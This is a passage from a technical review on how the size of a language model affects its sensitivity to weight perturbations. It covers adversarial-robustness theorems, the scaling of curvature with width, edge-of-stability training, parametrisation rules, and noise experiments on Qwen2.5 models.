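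The two cited papers provide little evidence on trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks, two to eight layers deep with 100 neurons per hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd. For most of 1,000 test digits, gradient descent found a harmful change with a length of a few units, compared with 28 for the digit itself.

### Applying the argument to weights

Neither paper includes the corresponding calculation for weights, but it is short for the network of Bubeck and colleagues. The gradient of the output with respect to wᵢ is proportional to x, and the gradients for all n units have a combined length of about √m. A weight change of length about 1/√m is therefore enough to change the answer to one input, whatever the width. Since the first-layer weights have a combined length of about √n, the change relative to them is only about 1/√(mn), where mn is nearly the whole parameter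 count.

The table compares three such networks, leaving out constant factors.

| Input dimension m | Width n | Parameters d | Harmful input change, relative to input | Harmful weight change, length | Harmful weight change, relative to weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 32 | 0.03 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 in 32 | 0.03 | 1 in 32,000 |
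| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 32,000 |

So the intuition of Chen et al. holds for this network if the budget limits the perturbation's relative length, but widening the network makes no difference if the budget limits absolute length. This is probably the most favourable case for the analogy, and it covers only one input to an untrained network.

Both theorems depend on a gradient that stays well above zero, but training pushes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights towards zero, and at a minimum it is zero. Ordinary training doesn't push the gradient with respect to the pixels towards zero in the same way. The theorems also hold only "with high probability" over the random choice of weights. Nearly every random choice gives a useless language model, so the theorems' conclusions could still fail for the few settings that training finds.

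To lower a benchmark score, a weight change must also spoil many answers at once. In the random network, two unrelated inputs are nearly perpendicular, so a weight change that flips the answer to one has little effect on the other. Flipping the answers to 100 unrelated inputs, with m much larger than 100, takes a change about ten times as large as flipping one does. But real prompts have far more in common than random vectors do, and some weight changes may harm almost all of them. Similarly, Bubeck and colleagues point out that in their ReLU network, moving any input along the direction Σ aᵢwᵢ raises the output, and moving it the opposite way lowers the output. The cliffs that Chen et al. found show that trained language models have weight directions that ruin scores on whole benchmarks, but the theorems don't predict this.

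Redundancy can also make the raw dimension a poor guide, even for inputs. Copying each pixel of an image four times quadruples m. If the classifier averages the copies, the smallest harmful change and the image both become twice as long, so the relative length of the change stays the same. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates that MNIST digits vary in slightly more than 10 effective dimensions and the photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, in about 40. Similarly, if many of a language model's weights do the same job, the model has fewer distinct directions than parameters.

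### Why smooth fitting needs many parameters

The main theorem of Bubeck and Sellke points in the opposite direction from the claim of Chen et al. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input, which is small for a smooth function. Suppose a network with d parameters fits N noisy training examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Then, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

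√(Nm/d)

With about N parameters, a network can fit the N examples, but its output must change sharply under some small input changes. A smooth fit takes about Nm parameters. The proof works by counting functions. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits N randomly labelled examples with probability at most about exp(−Nm/L²), and a family with d parameters contains only about exp(d) meaningfully different functions. So unless d is at least about Nm/L², probably none of them fits. The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution on which smooth functions stay close to their average, as they do on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the same rate with different explicit constants.

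Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real data, though they call the comparison highly speculative. For MNIST, with 60,000 examples and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law implies that robustness needs one to ten million parameters. Earlier experiments had found a sharp gain in adversarial accuracy at around 200,000 parameters and further gains up to three million. For ImageNet, the law implies 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than networks trained for robustness had at the time.

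The theorem would suggest that larger models can be more robust to weight perturbations only if results about inputs carried over to weights. By itself, it places almost no constraint on sensitivity to weights. It assumes that the output moves by at most J times the length of any weight change, and J enters the bound only inside a logarithm. A thousandfold increase in J would add about 7 to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke derive an upper limit on J for deep networks that rises with the parameter count, but real networks may be far below it. Even for inputs, the theorem shows only that smoothness requires many parameters, so a large network can still be very rough.

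### From embedding weights to embedded inputs

Chen et al. also propose a direct link between weights and inputs. A language model's first layer, the embedding layer, turns each token into a vector by looking up a column of a matrix W. If x has a 1 in the token's position and zeros elsewhere, that column is Wx. Changing the weights by δ_W or the input by δ_x gives

(W + δ_W)x = Wx + δ_W x

W(x + δ_x) = Wx + Wδ_x

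The results are the same when Wδ_x = δ_W x. Chen et al. assume that W is onto, meaning every possible vector is Wz for some z, so there is always a δ_x that satisfies this equation. They infer that a model fragile to changes in its embedding weights is also fragile to changes in its input. They think this helps explain why language models are vulnerable both to harmful fine-tuning and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training.

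The reverse inference, from input fragility to weight fragility, is more useful here. If a token occurs once in a prompt, an attacker can reproduce any change to its vector by adding the same change to the token's column of W. The two changes have the same length, so for that prompt, the worst weight change of a given length is at least as harmful as the worst change of that length to the token's vector. A model that is robust to changes in embedded inputs can still be fragile to weight changes, because an attacker can also change all the other weights.

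Chen et al. call their analysis heuristic and say it considers only the first layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the embedding matrix holds about 7% of the parameters. Changing the input generally can't reproduce the effect of changing a deeper weight.

Another limit is that the δ_x that matches a weight change is usually a mixture of tokens, which nobody can type. Replacing one actual token with another has the same effect as a weight change whose size equals the distance between the two tokens' columns, so Chen et al. apply their fine-tuning guarantee to token swaps. With the figures given earlier, however, the guaranteed score stays above 0.5 only up to a distance of about 0.004. At the width of Qwen2.5-7B, which is 3,584 entries, two vectors that differ by only 0.0001 in every entry are already 0.006 apart. Chen et al. mention a word with and without a leading space as a typical close pair, and concede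 that only a small fraction of swaps have negligible effects. Their bound also excludes attacks that change how the text splits into tokens, such as random capitalisation.

### Input robustness in larger models

Larger language models are often harder to fool with altered text, but not reliably so. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024; published at ICML 2025) tested two families of open models, Pythia from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion. The main attack appends ten tokens chosen using gradients. On film reviews, it fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a task about word length, size made no difference. An earlier report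 from the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając et al., 2024), found that chance factors such as the random seed could outweigh a doubling in size and sometimes a tenfold increase.

Other studies of models without adversarial training have similarly mixed results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models (which score the quality of a text) with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared how well 21 language models learn from examples in a prompt that an attacker has tampered with. Robustness tended to rise with capacity among models that could do the task, although one 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than its 7-billion-parameter counterpart.

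Larger size improves robustness to adversarial inputs more consistently after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer adversarial examples but more computation to become robust through this training. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found a regular relation between size and adversarial robustness in search models only after adversarial training.

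Safety-trained chat models also show some benefit from size. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient-based jailbreaks succeeded against 99%, 81% and 73% of harmful requests for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For fixed-template attacks, which take little computation, the figures were 99%, 98% and 94%. Reaching a 50% success rate with the gradient-based attack took 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, but each step also takes more computation on a larger model, roughly in proportion to its size, so the comparison again depends on the attack budget.

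The trend is steadier for changes that nobody optimised against the model. *FLUKE* (2025) measured how much spelling changes disturb Llama-3.1's answers to mathematics problems, and the figure fell from 10% at 8 billion parameters to 2% at both 70 billion and 405 billion. The figure for negation stayed near 20% at every size. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split text into tokens in unusual ways, and the resulting performance loss on multilingual mathematics was 21% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 16% for one with 14 billion. For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of its attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average includes random noise, masks and ordinary image corruptions, so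 it is closer to a test of random directions than of the worst one.

These results are weak evidence about weight perturbations. Howe and colleagues gave the attacker the same ten tokens at every model size, whereas an attacker on the weights gains new directions with every added parameter. Training on attacked prompts also doesn't directly teach a model to withstand changes to its weights. If larger models had been clearly more fragile to adversarial inputs, the embedding argument would have given some reason to expect their weights to be more fragile too. But greater robustness to inputs doesn't support the conclusion that the weights are more robust. A 12-billion-parameter model that resists ten added tokens better than a small one could still be damaged more by a weight change of the same length.

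## What theory says about the steepest direction as networks widen

Near a minimum, the worst weight change of length r raises the loss by ½r²λ, where λ is the largest curvature of the loss. If λ rises with width, the worst change of the same length does more harm in a wider network. That would support the second premise behind Chen et al.'s claim that harm grows with the number of dimensions. λ does rise with width in networks with random weights, but training can undo this. Whether it does depends mostly on the learning rate and on how engineers rescale the weights of wider networks.

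### Networks with random weights

In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) calculated typical eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix for fully connected networks with random weights of the size usual at the start of training. As the width n grows, the mean eigenvalue falls as 1/n and the largest grows in proportion to n.

These are eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which is easier to analyse than the Hessian. For a network with one output f, the matrix is the average over all examples of the gradient of f multiplied by itself:

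F = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

For a small weight change δ, the number δᵀFδ is the average squared change in the output. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the Hessian is

H = F − average of (y − f)∇²f

where y is the correct output and ∇²f holds the second derivatives of the network's output. The two matrices are equal when the network fits every example exactly, and on average also when its remaining errors are pure noise. In the toy model with two weights they are equal everywhere, because its output is linear in the weights and ∇²f is zero. A language model can never be certain of the next token, but the extra term in its Hessian also averages to zero if its probabilities match the true frequencies.

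The growth with n comes from the length of the gradient. The derivative of f with respect to the weight between two units is the activation of the sending unit times the sensitivity of f to the receiving unit. The sum of the squared derivatives over a layer is therefore the sum of the squared activations times the sum of the squared sensitivities. The n activations are each around 1 in size, so the sum of their squares is proportional to n, while the sum of the squared sensitivities is constant. The squared length of the whole gradient is then a·n for some constant a.

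The gradients for two different inputs also overlap. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products gives b·n, where b is smaller than a. For N examples, the largest eigenvalue is then

λ = n(a + (N − 1)b)/N

which is close to b·n when N is large. All the eigenvalues together add up to a·n, and there are about n² of them, so their mean is proportional to 1/n. The table uses a = 1, b = ½ and exactly n² parameters.

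| Width n | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Mean eigenvalue | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 500 | 0.001 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 5,000 | 0.0001 | 50 million |

The last column is also the ratio of worst-case to random damage for perturbations of equal length. This ratio grows as n², so it is proportional to the parameter count.

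A step along the steepest direction changes the output by the same amount and in the same direction for every input. This removes one doubt about the argument from adversarial inputs, in which a weight change that flipped one answer had little effect on unrelated ones. Inputs overlap in this way with ReLU units because the units' outputs are never negative, so any two inputs activate a layer in partly the same pattern. Bias terms, constants added to each unit's input, have a similar effect. If a network has no bias terms and its activation function is odd (f(−x) = −f(x), as for tanh), b is zero, and Karakida and colleagues leave that case open.

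They checked the formulas on random three-layer networks with tanh, ReLU and linear units, and the measured eigenvalues agreed well with the theory at large widths. The top eigenvalue also rises with depth, since every layer contributes to a and b. A companion paper, *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019), extends the analysis to softmax outputs, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities. The spectrum is again very uneven, with one outlying eigenvalue for each class.

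The basic theorem assumes few outputs, but a language model has one output per token in its vocabulary, often over 100,000, which is far more than the width of its layers. If the number of outputs grows with the width, the largest eigenvalue grows at least as fast as n and at most as fast as n². Developers usually keep the vocabulary fixed across a model family, though, so the case with a fixed number of outputs is probably the better guide to how such a family scales.

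### What this means for damage

The damage depends on the curvature and on the length of the step the budget allows. With n² random weights of size 1/√n, the allowed step grows as √n if its length is a fixed fraction of the weights' length, and as n if the noise per weight is fixed. The table shows the effect of making a random network ten times as wide, which gives it a hundred times as many parameters.

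| Budget | Allowed length | Worst-case damage | Random damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed length | unchanged | 10 times as large | a tenth as large |
| Fixed per-weight noise | 10 times | 1,000 times as large | 10 times as large |
| Fixed relative length | 3.2 times | 100 times as large | unchanged |

This is the strongest theoretical case for Chen et al.'s claim. The worst direction does more damage in the wider network under all three budgets. Under per-weight noise, the budget they chose, the damage grows as n³, or as the parameter count to the power 1.5. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters would therefore multiply the damage by about 52. If curvature stayed constant, the perturbation's extra length alone would multiply it by 14.

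The growth at fixed length partly depends on how the network scales its stored weights. Each weight can be stored at a typical size of 1 and multiplied by 1/√n when used. The network computes the same function, but changing a stored weight by a given amount has only 1/√n of its former effect, which divides the curvature by n. Karakida and colleagues show that the eigenvalue statistics then no longer depend on width, so the worst-case damage at fixed length stops growing. At fixed relative length, the damage still grows as n², because larger stored weights allow a proportionally larger perturbation.

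### Harmful changes with a small spectral norm

Theory gives a more reassuring result for a budget based on the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a weight change can lengthen a vector), at least for a network's hidden layers. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) studies ReLU networks near their random starting weights. It proves that, with high probability, every weight change whose spectral norm is at most ω in each hidden layer moves any layer's activations by at most about ωL^(5/2), where L is the number of layers. Each layer's activation vector has a length of about 1, so a small enough ω barely changes it. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the change with full knowledge of the weights, and it doesn't weaken as the network widens.

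The proof requires ω to be below some inverse power of the depth. The main theorem about training also requires the width to be polynomial in the depth and the number of examples, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that these polynomials are too large for practical networks.

The output can change substantially even when the hidden layers barely change. In their networks, the vector of weights leading to a single output has a length of about √n, where n is the width, so a small shift in the last hidden layer can move the output about √n times as much. At a width of 10,000, that is a factor of 100. They note that the permitted changes are large enough to alter the outputs completely and fit the training data.

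Their bounds on the loss agree with the Fisher matrix results, since the term quadratic in the perturbation is proportional to n. They also prove that, near the random initial weights, the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to n times the current loss, for a fixed dataset and number of outputs. For a perturbation of fixed length, the largest first-order rise in loss therefore grows at least as √n if the current loss stays the same. This lower bound shrinks to zero as training brings the loss towards zero.

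### How the learning rate limits curvature

Karakida and colleagues combine their theorem with gradient descent's stability limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and conclude that the largest usable learning rate shrinks as 1/n. They trained four-layer networks on artificial data and handwritten digits, using many combinations of width and learning rate. The predicted limit matched the learning rate at which training began to diverge.

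So a wide network whose loss is steeply curved at its random initial weights needs either a small learning rate or to reach weights where the curvature is lower. In practice, the curvature often ends up close to the limit of 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate η of 0.01. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the top curvature tends to rise during training, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it passes the limit, the weights start to overshoot along the steepest direction, but the loss keeps falling, unevenly, while the curvature stays near 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability.

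Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training does not diverge there. Growing overshoots move the weights into a region where the loss surface is less curved, and the overshoots then shrink. The curvature starts rising again, and the cycle repeats.

Substituting λ = 2/η into ½r²λ gives

worst-case rise ≈ r²/η

which contains neither the width nor the parameter count. If two networks of different sizes both end at the edge of stability with the same learning rate, a fixed-length attacker can do about the same damage to each of them. If the engineers lower η as 1/n to keep the wider network stable, the ceiling on curvature rises in proportion to n. That would allow the same growth as in random networks, although the curvature need not rise all the way to the ceiling.

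Cohen and colleagues also found that when they cut the learning rate partway through training, the curvature immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit. Developers of language models usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a finished model may be steeper than it was halfway through. The difference may depend on how long it trained at the lower rate.

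The limit is less exact when each training step uses only a small batch of examples, as it does for every large model. According to *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, the average curvature of the batch losses along their own gradients then settles at 2/η, while the top curvature over the full dataset can differ from 2/η. Even where the limit applies, curvature in the steepest direction can exceed it. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer at the edge of stability and found several eigenvalues between 5% and 14% above 2/η, although the curvature along the steps that training took equaled 2/η.

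Adam has a limit of its own. The optimiser divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so it takes relatively larger steps where gradients are small. Its stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian P^−½HP^−½, where P is the diagonal matrix of these typical sizes. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the threshold for its largest eigenvalue:

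(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

Here γ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and β₁ controls how much of the previous steps Adam carries forward. At the common setting of β₁ = 0.9, the last factor is 19, so the threshold is about 38/η.

This gives only a loose limit on the damage from a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length. If every entry of P were equal to p, the limit on ordinary top curvature would be about 38p/η. But gradients differ in size from weight to weight, so a direction made up of weights with large gradients can be much steeper than average without making Adam unstable.

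### Three rules for widening a network

A parametrisation is a rule for changing the initial weights, layer multipliers and learning rates with width. A small network with one input, n hidden units without an activation function, and one output shows how much the rule matters. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight eᵢ and an outgoing weight vᵢ. The only training example has input 1 and correct output 1.

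Under the standard parametrisation, the output is Σeᵢvᵢ, with eᵢ starting around 1 and vᵢ around 1/√n. The neural-tangent and maximal-update parametrisations start all the weights around 1, but the first divides the sum by √n and the second divides it by n. At a perfect fit, the top curvature of half the squared error equals the squared length of the output's gradient, which is (Σeᵢ² + Σvᵢ²)/d², where d is the divisor (1, √n or n respectively). The table gives the approximate result of training with very small steps.

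| Parametrisation | Output | Top curvature, n = 100 | Top curvature, n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Σeᵢvᵢ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Neural-tangent | Σeᵢvᵢ/√n | 2 | 2 |
| Maximal-update | Σeᵢvᵢ/n | 0.028 | 0.00028 |

Training under the standard rule need not end at a steep solution. A perfect fit can have a curvature as low as 2 at any width, since Σeᵢ² + Σvᵢ² is at least 2Σeᵢvᵢ. The result is steep because very small steps leave the weights close to where they started, whereas large steps would have forced them somewhere flatter.

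The other two rules differ in how far the weights have to move. Under the maximal-update rule, the products eᵢvᵢ must average 1 for the output to be right, so training has to change every pair of weights by an amount comparable to its initial size. The curvature rises from 2/n to about 2.8/n during training. Under the neural-tangent rule, the products need to average only 1/√n, so in a wide network the weights and the curvature hardly change. In theorists' terms, a wide maximal-update network learns features, meaning useful internal representations, while a very wide neural-tangent network does not.

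Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, measured the top curvature of real networks throughout training under these rules. They multiplied the Hessian H by γ², where γ is the extra factor by which the network divides its output. This factor is 1 for the neural-tangent rule and √n, up to a constant, for maximal-update. They set the learning rate to η₀γ², with the same η₀ at every width, so the stability condition is that the top eigenvalue of γ²H stay below 2/η₀.

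In small convolutional networks trained to classify images, this scaled curvature followed nearly the same path at every width under the maximal-update rule and levelled off close to 2/η₀, although the wider networks reached a lower loss. Only the largest eigenvalues matched this closely, while smaller ones depended on width early in training. Under the neural-tangent rule, wider networks had lower top curvature because they sharpened less. Under the standard rule, the curves for different widths separated. The paper reports consistent results for GPT-2-style language models and for training with Adam.

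Noci and colleagues also prove a version of the result for two-layer linear networks. After a change of variables, the equations for training under the maximal-update rule don't contain the width, and only the random starting point depends on it. If training ends exactly at the edge of stability, the final scaled curvature lies in a narrow range that starts at 2/η₀ and has the same bounds at every width.

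### From scaled curvature to raw length

Under the maximal-update rule, γ² is proportional to n, so when the top eigenvalue of γ²H stays constant, the top eigenvalue of H, which measures curvature in the stored weights, falls as 1/n. The worst perturbation of a fixed length therefore does less damage to a wider network, provided the weights are stored at a size of around 1. If the hidden weights are instead stored at the more usual size of 1/√n, with the multiplier absorbed into them, the curvature within the hidden layers is n times larger, which cancels the 1/n fall and makes it independent of width.

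The next table combines these results with the step lengths each budget allows, for networks with most of their weights in square hidden layers. It assumes that training leaves the typical size of a weight roughly unchanged.

| Budget | Random network, weights of size 1/√n | Maximal-update, weights of size 1 | Maximal-update, hidden weights of size 1/√n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed length | n | 1/n | constant |
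| Fixed per-weight noise | n³ | n | n² |
| Fixed relative length | n² | n | n |

At fixed relative length, the worst-case damage still grows with width, but as the square root of the parameter count rather than in proportion to it. This result is the same for either way of storing the weights. The claim of Chen et al. therefore holds in a weaker form under two of the budgets and fails under a fixed length.

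The output layer is an exception. If its multiplier is also absorbed into its weights, the top curvature can grow with width again, for the same reason as in the earlier single-layer example. Leaving the multiplier outside the weights avoids this. It also cancels the √n amplification in the networks of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, so near the starting weights, a change to the hidden weights with small spectral norm would move the output only slightly at any width.

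Developers usually make larger language models deeper as well as wider, and the evidence on depth is less consistent. Noci and colleagues found that an extended version of the maximal-update rule kept curvature consistent across depths when each block of the network contained one layer. With two or more layers per block, as in a transformer, curvature varied with depth. Curvature also began to fall late in training, at a point that depended on width even under the maximal-update rule. Their experiments were small because estimating Hessians takes a lot of computation, and they say it would be interesting to see whether the pattern holds at a larger scale.

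### Measurements on large language models

Kalra and colleagues say that most studies of top curvature have used networks with around 10 million parameters. They propose a measure called critical sharpness, which needs less compute and works on far larger models. Starting from a trained model, they compute the optimiser's next step and search for the smallest learning rate at which that step would raise the loss. The search usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and the critical sharpness is 2 divided by the resulting learning rate.

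They measured critical sharpness on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It fell rapidly at first, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pre-training and a further stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text. The theory predicts this rise because the learning rate was falling over most of this period. Progressive sharpening therefore also occurs in models of this size.

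Critical sharpness gives little information about the worst direction because it is measured along the optimiser's next step. For gradient descent on a locally quadratic loss, it is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the critical learning rate reached 40 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which would make the critical sharpness only a twentieth of that eigenvalue. They also used batches a sixtieth the size of those in the original training, which changes the stability threshold, and rebuilt Adam's running estimates because the original ones weren't available.

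In one experiment, they computed update steps from mixtures of mathematics and ordinary web text, then measured each step's sharpness, or how quickly it would raise the loss, on various tasks. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the sharpness for web text was about ten times that for the other tasks. An update that improves a model on one kind of text can therefore follow a fairly steep direction for another.

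Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They moved the weights a short distance ε forward and backward along a line, compared the gradients at the two points, and repeated this for ten directions in sequence. They used short passages of encyclopedia text and call the plot "only indicative", partly because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model.

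The measured Hessian has some very large negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves steeply downwards in some directions. The Fisher matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, so it does not equal the Hessian here. The model is also not at a minimum for this text, so a limit on curvature would not by itself limit the worst-case damage.

Neither paper compares the top curvature of different sizes under one training recipe. Kalra and colleagues also studied a transformer with about 100 million parameters, but they trained it on different data and with a different schedule from OLMo-2. Granziol and Juarev come closer with two Pythia models, which have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on the same dataset. They report that the larger model's estimated spectrum was more stable as they varied ε. They do not say which model's top eigenvalue was larger, and a stable spectrum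 can still have a very large one.

Even a careful comparison of top curvature would describe only small steps. The clearest spectra in the Pythia experiments came from moving the weights a total distance of 0.0001 to 0.001. The random noise that Qwen2.5-7B largely tolerates has a length of about 251, at least 250,000 times as long. The quadratic formula can go wrong at much shorter distances than that. For the earlier network with output θ₁θ₂x and weights (1, 1), it predicts that a step of length 1 in the steepest direction will raise the loss by 1.0, but the actual rise is 1.8. At length 10 it predicts a rise of 100, but the loss rises by about 2,060. In a language model, the formula can also overestimate the rise at first, if the loss stays nearly flat up to some distance and then climbs sharply.

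## What happens along random directions as models grow

Chen et al. traced the basins of six models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They moved each model's weights along a random direction in growing steps and tested the model at each step on safety (refusing harmful requests), school mathematics, general knowledge and short programming tasks.

The scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fall smoothly as the noise grows, with no clear basin (a range of noise over which scores stay nearly flat). Larger models have a basin, and it widens with model size. The 32-billion model's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. The table gives the share of programming tasks that the 7-billion model solved.

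| Noise per weight (σ) | Coding score, Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.0045 | 0.54 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The safety score stayed at exactly 1 for σ up to 0.001, and the scores for mathematics (0.84) and general knowledge (0.76) did not change for σ up to 0.0015.

The choice of budget hardly matters for this comparison. If the 32-billion-parameter model tolerates twice the noise per weight, it tolerates a perturbation about 4.3 times as long, because it also has more weights. Relative to the length of its weight vector, the perturbation it tolerates is probably at least twice as large, since wider networks usually have smaller weights. In networks with random weights, the same noise per weight does more damage as width grows, so the trend that Chen et al. found must come from training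 or some other difference between the models.

This evidence comes from one model family, and each plot follows one random direction, although Chen et al. report that other directions gave nearly identical results. They also rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, which hides how far each model's score could fall. Noise levels are hard to compare between families. Chen et al. trained a GPT-2-style model with 127 million parameters, and noise of σ = 0.01 raised its loss only from 3.05 to 3.13. Less noise than that stops Qwen2.5-7B from solving any programming task. Loss and coding scores are different measures of damage, but someone comparing these two models at equal σ could easily conclude that the smaller one was more robust.

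### Noise levels that disagree

Some of the noise levels that Chen et al. report contradict each other. In the main text, they base their fine-tuning guarantee on σ = 0.003, at which Qwen2.5-7B keeps a safety score of at least 0.9, but in an appendix they give the chosen level as 0.03. They also report, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score at its best value at σ = 0.01, and over 65% do at σ = 0.02. But in their raw scores, safety is perfect only up to σ = 0.001, and coding performance has collapsed by the time σ reaches 0.006.

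Dividing the larger figures by ten would make all the figures consistent, so a misplaced decimal point is the likely cause, though Chen et al. don't mention one. The comparison between model sizes holds either way because it depends on the ratio of the widths.

### Why the floor is flat

The basin appears only when the test marks each answer right or wrong. When Chen et al. plotted a score based on the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B gives to the right answers, the curve was smooth and had no flat floor. They think this is why earlier researchers, who used such scores, saw performance decline gradually.

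Right-or-wrong scoring can produce a flat floor by itself. In these tests, the model always outputs the most probable token, so noise changes the output only when it makes another token more probable than the right one. If noise lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the output stays the same.

Accuracy drops more abruptly with increasing noise when answers are long. Suppose an answer needs 200 tokens, the correct token scores 4 points above the next-best token at each step, and the noise adds an independent random error to each gap. Doubling the noise can then cut the chance of getting every token right from near certainty to almost zero.

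| Typical error in the lead | One token right | All 200 right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.997% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 99.6% | 46% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1% |

Chen et al. argue that the basin is more than this kind of thresholding. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, then repeated the request with nine different draws of noise. The wording of the replies changed, but every reply was a refusal. So the noise was strong enough to change which tokens ranked highest, but the model still behaved safely, which they call semantic stability.

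The example rules out the simplest explanation, that the output stays the same token for token, but only for one prompt. A safety test that accepts any refusal also applies a threshold, to meaning instead of tokens. Thresholding probably explains much of the flatness. It might also explain part of the growth with size, if larger models have wider margins on the same questions. Chen et al. found wider basins on easier benchmarks, which is consistent with this. They suggest that training favours flat regions and that large networks have many equivalent solutions close together, but they don't test these explanations against each other.

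A larger model's benchmark scores can hold up under more noise than a smaller model's, even if its loss starts rising at the same noise level. The effect of size can therefore depend on whether damage means lower scores or higher loss.

### Random changes that improve a model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for random perturbations that make a model better. They define solution density as the probability that Gaussian noise δ improves the score s by at least a margin m:

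density(m) = P[s(θ + δ) ≥ s(θ) + m]

The random perturbations had σ = 0.001, which is well inside the basin of Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size for several values of m. The small models are near a local peak of accuracy, so most changes make them worse. Many random changes to the large models raise their score on at least one reasoning task.

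Performance within the basin therefore varies more than the benchmark averages of Chen et al. suggest. Gan and Isola also scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. In larger models, a perturbation's rank on one task predicted its rank on another less well. Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbed models are specialists, and that the changes that most improve one task tend to hurt others. A high solution density can occur alongside many small drops in performance, so it doesn't directly measure robustness.

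They turned the finding into a training method that draws up to 5,000 random perturbations, keeps the best 50 and answers by a vote among the resulting models. With equal training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. But picking the best of 5,000 draws is a very weak search, because to first order the best draw has only about 3.7 times the effect of a typical one, far less than a step of the same length along the gradient.

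In October 2026, a follow-up by Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, disputed the explanation. They reproduced the gains, then obtained similar ones without changing the weights. They added a fixed random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary, selected the sets of random numbers that did best on a small test, and combined the resulting answers by vote. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from 63.3% to 81.3%. Perturbing all the weights, with the same number of draws and votes, reached 74.7%. At 5,000 draws each, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference on 22 of 28 model-task pairs.

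For strong models, ordinary random sampling followed by a vote also did about as well, but weaker models needed the selection step. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting are enough to produce the gains, though they don't rule out useful structure around the weights. Their objection applies mainly to the training method. It doesn't explain why the density rises with size, but it makes it more plausible that small shifts in token preferences are enough to correct a large model's format or style. Gan and Isola had already attributed part of their gains to better formatting.

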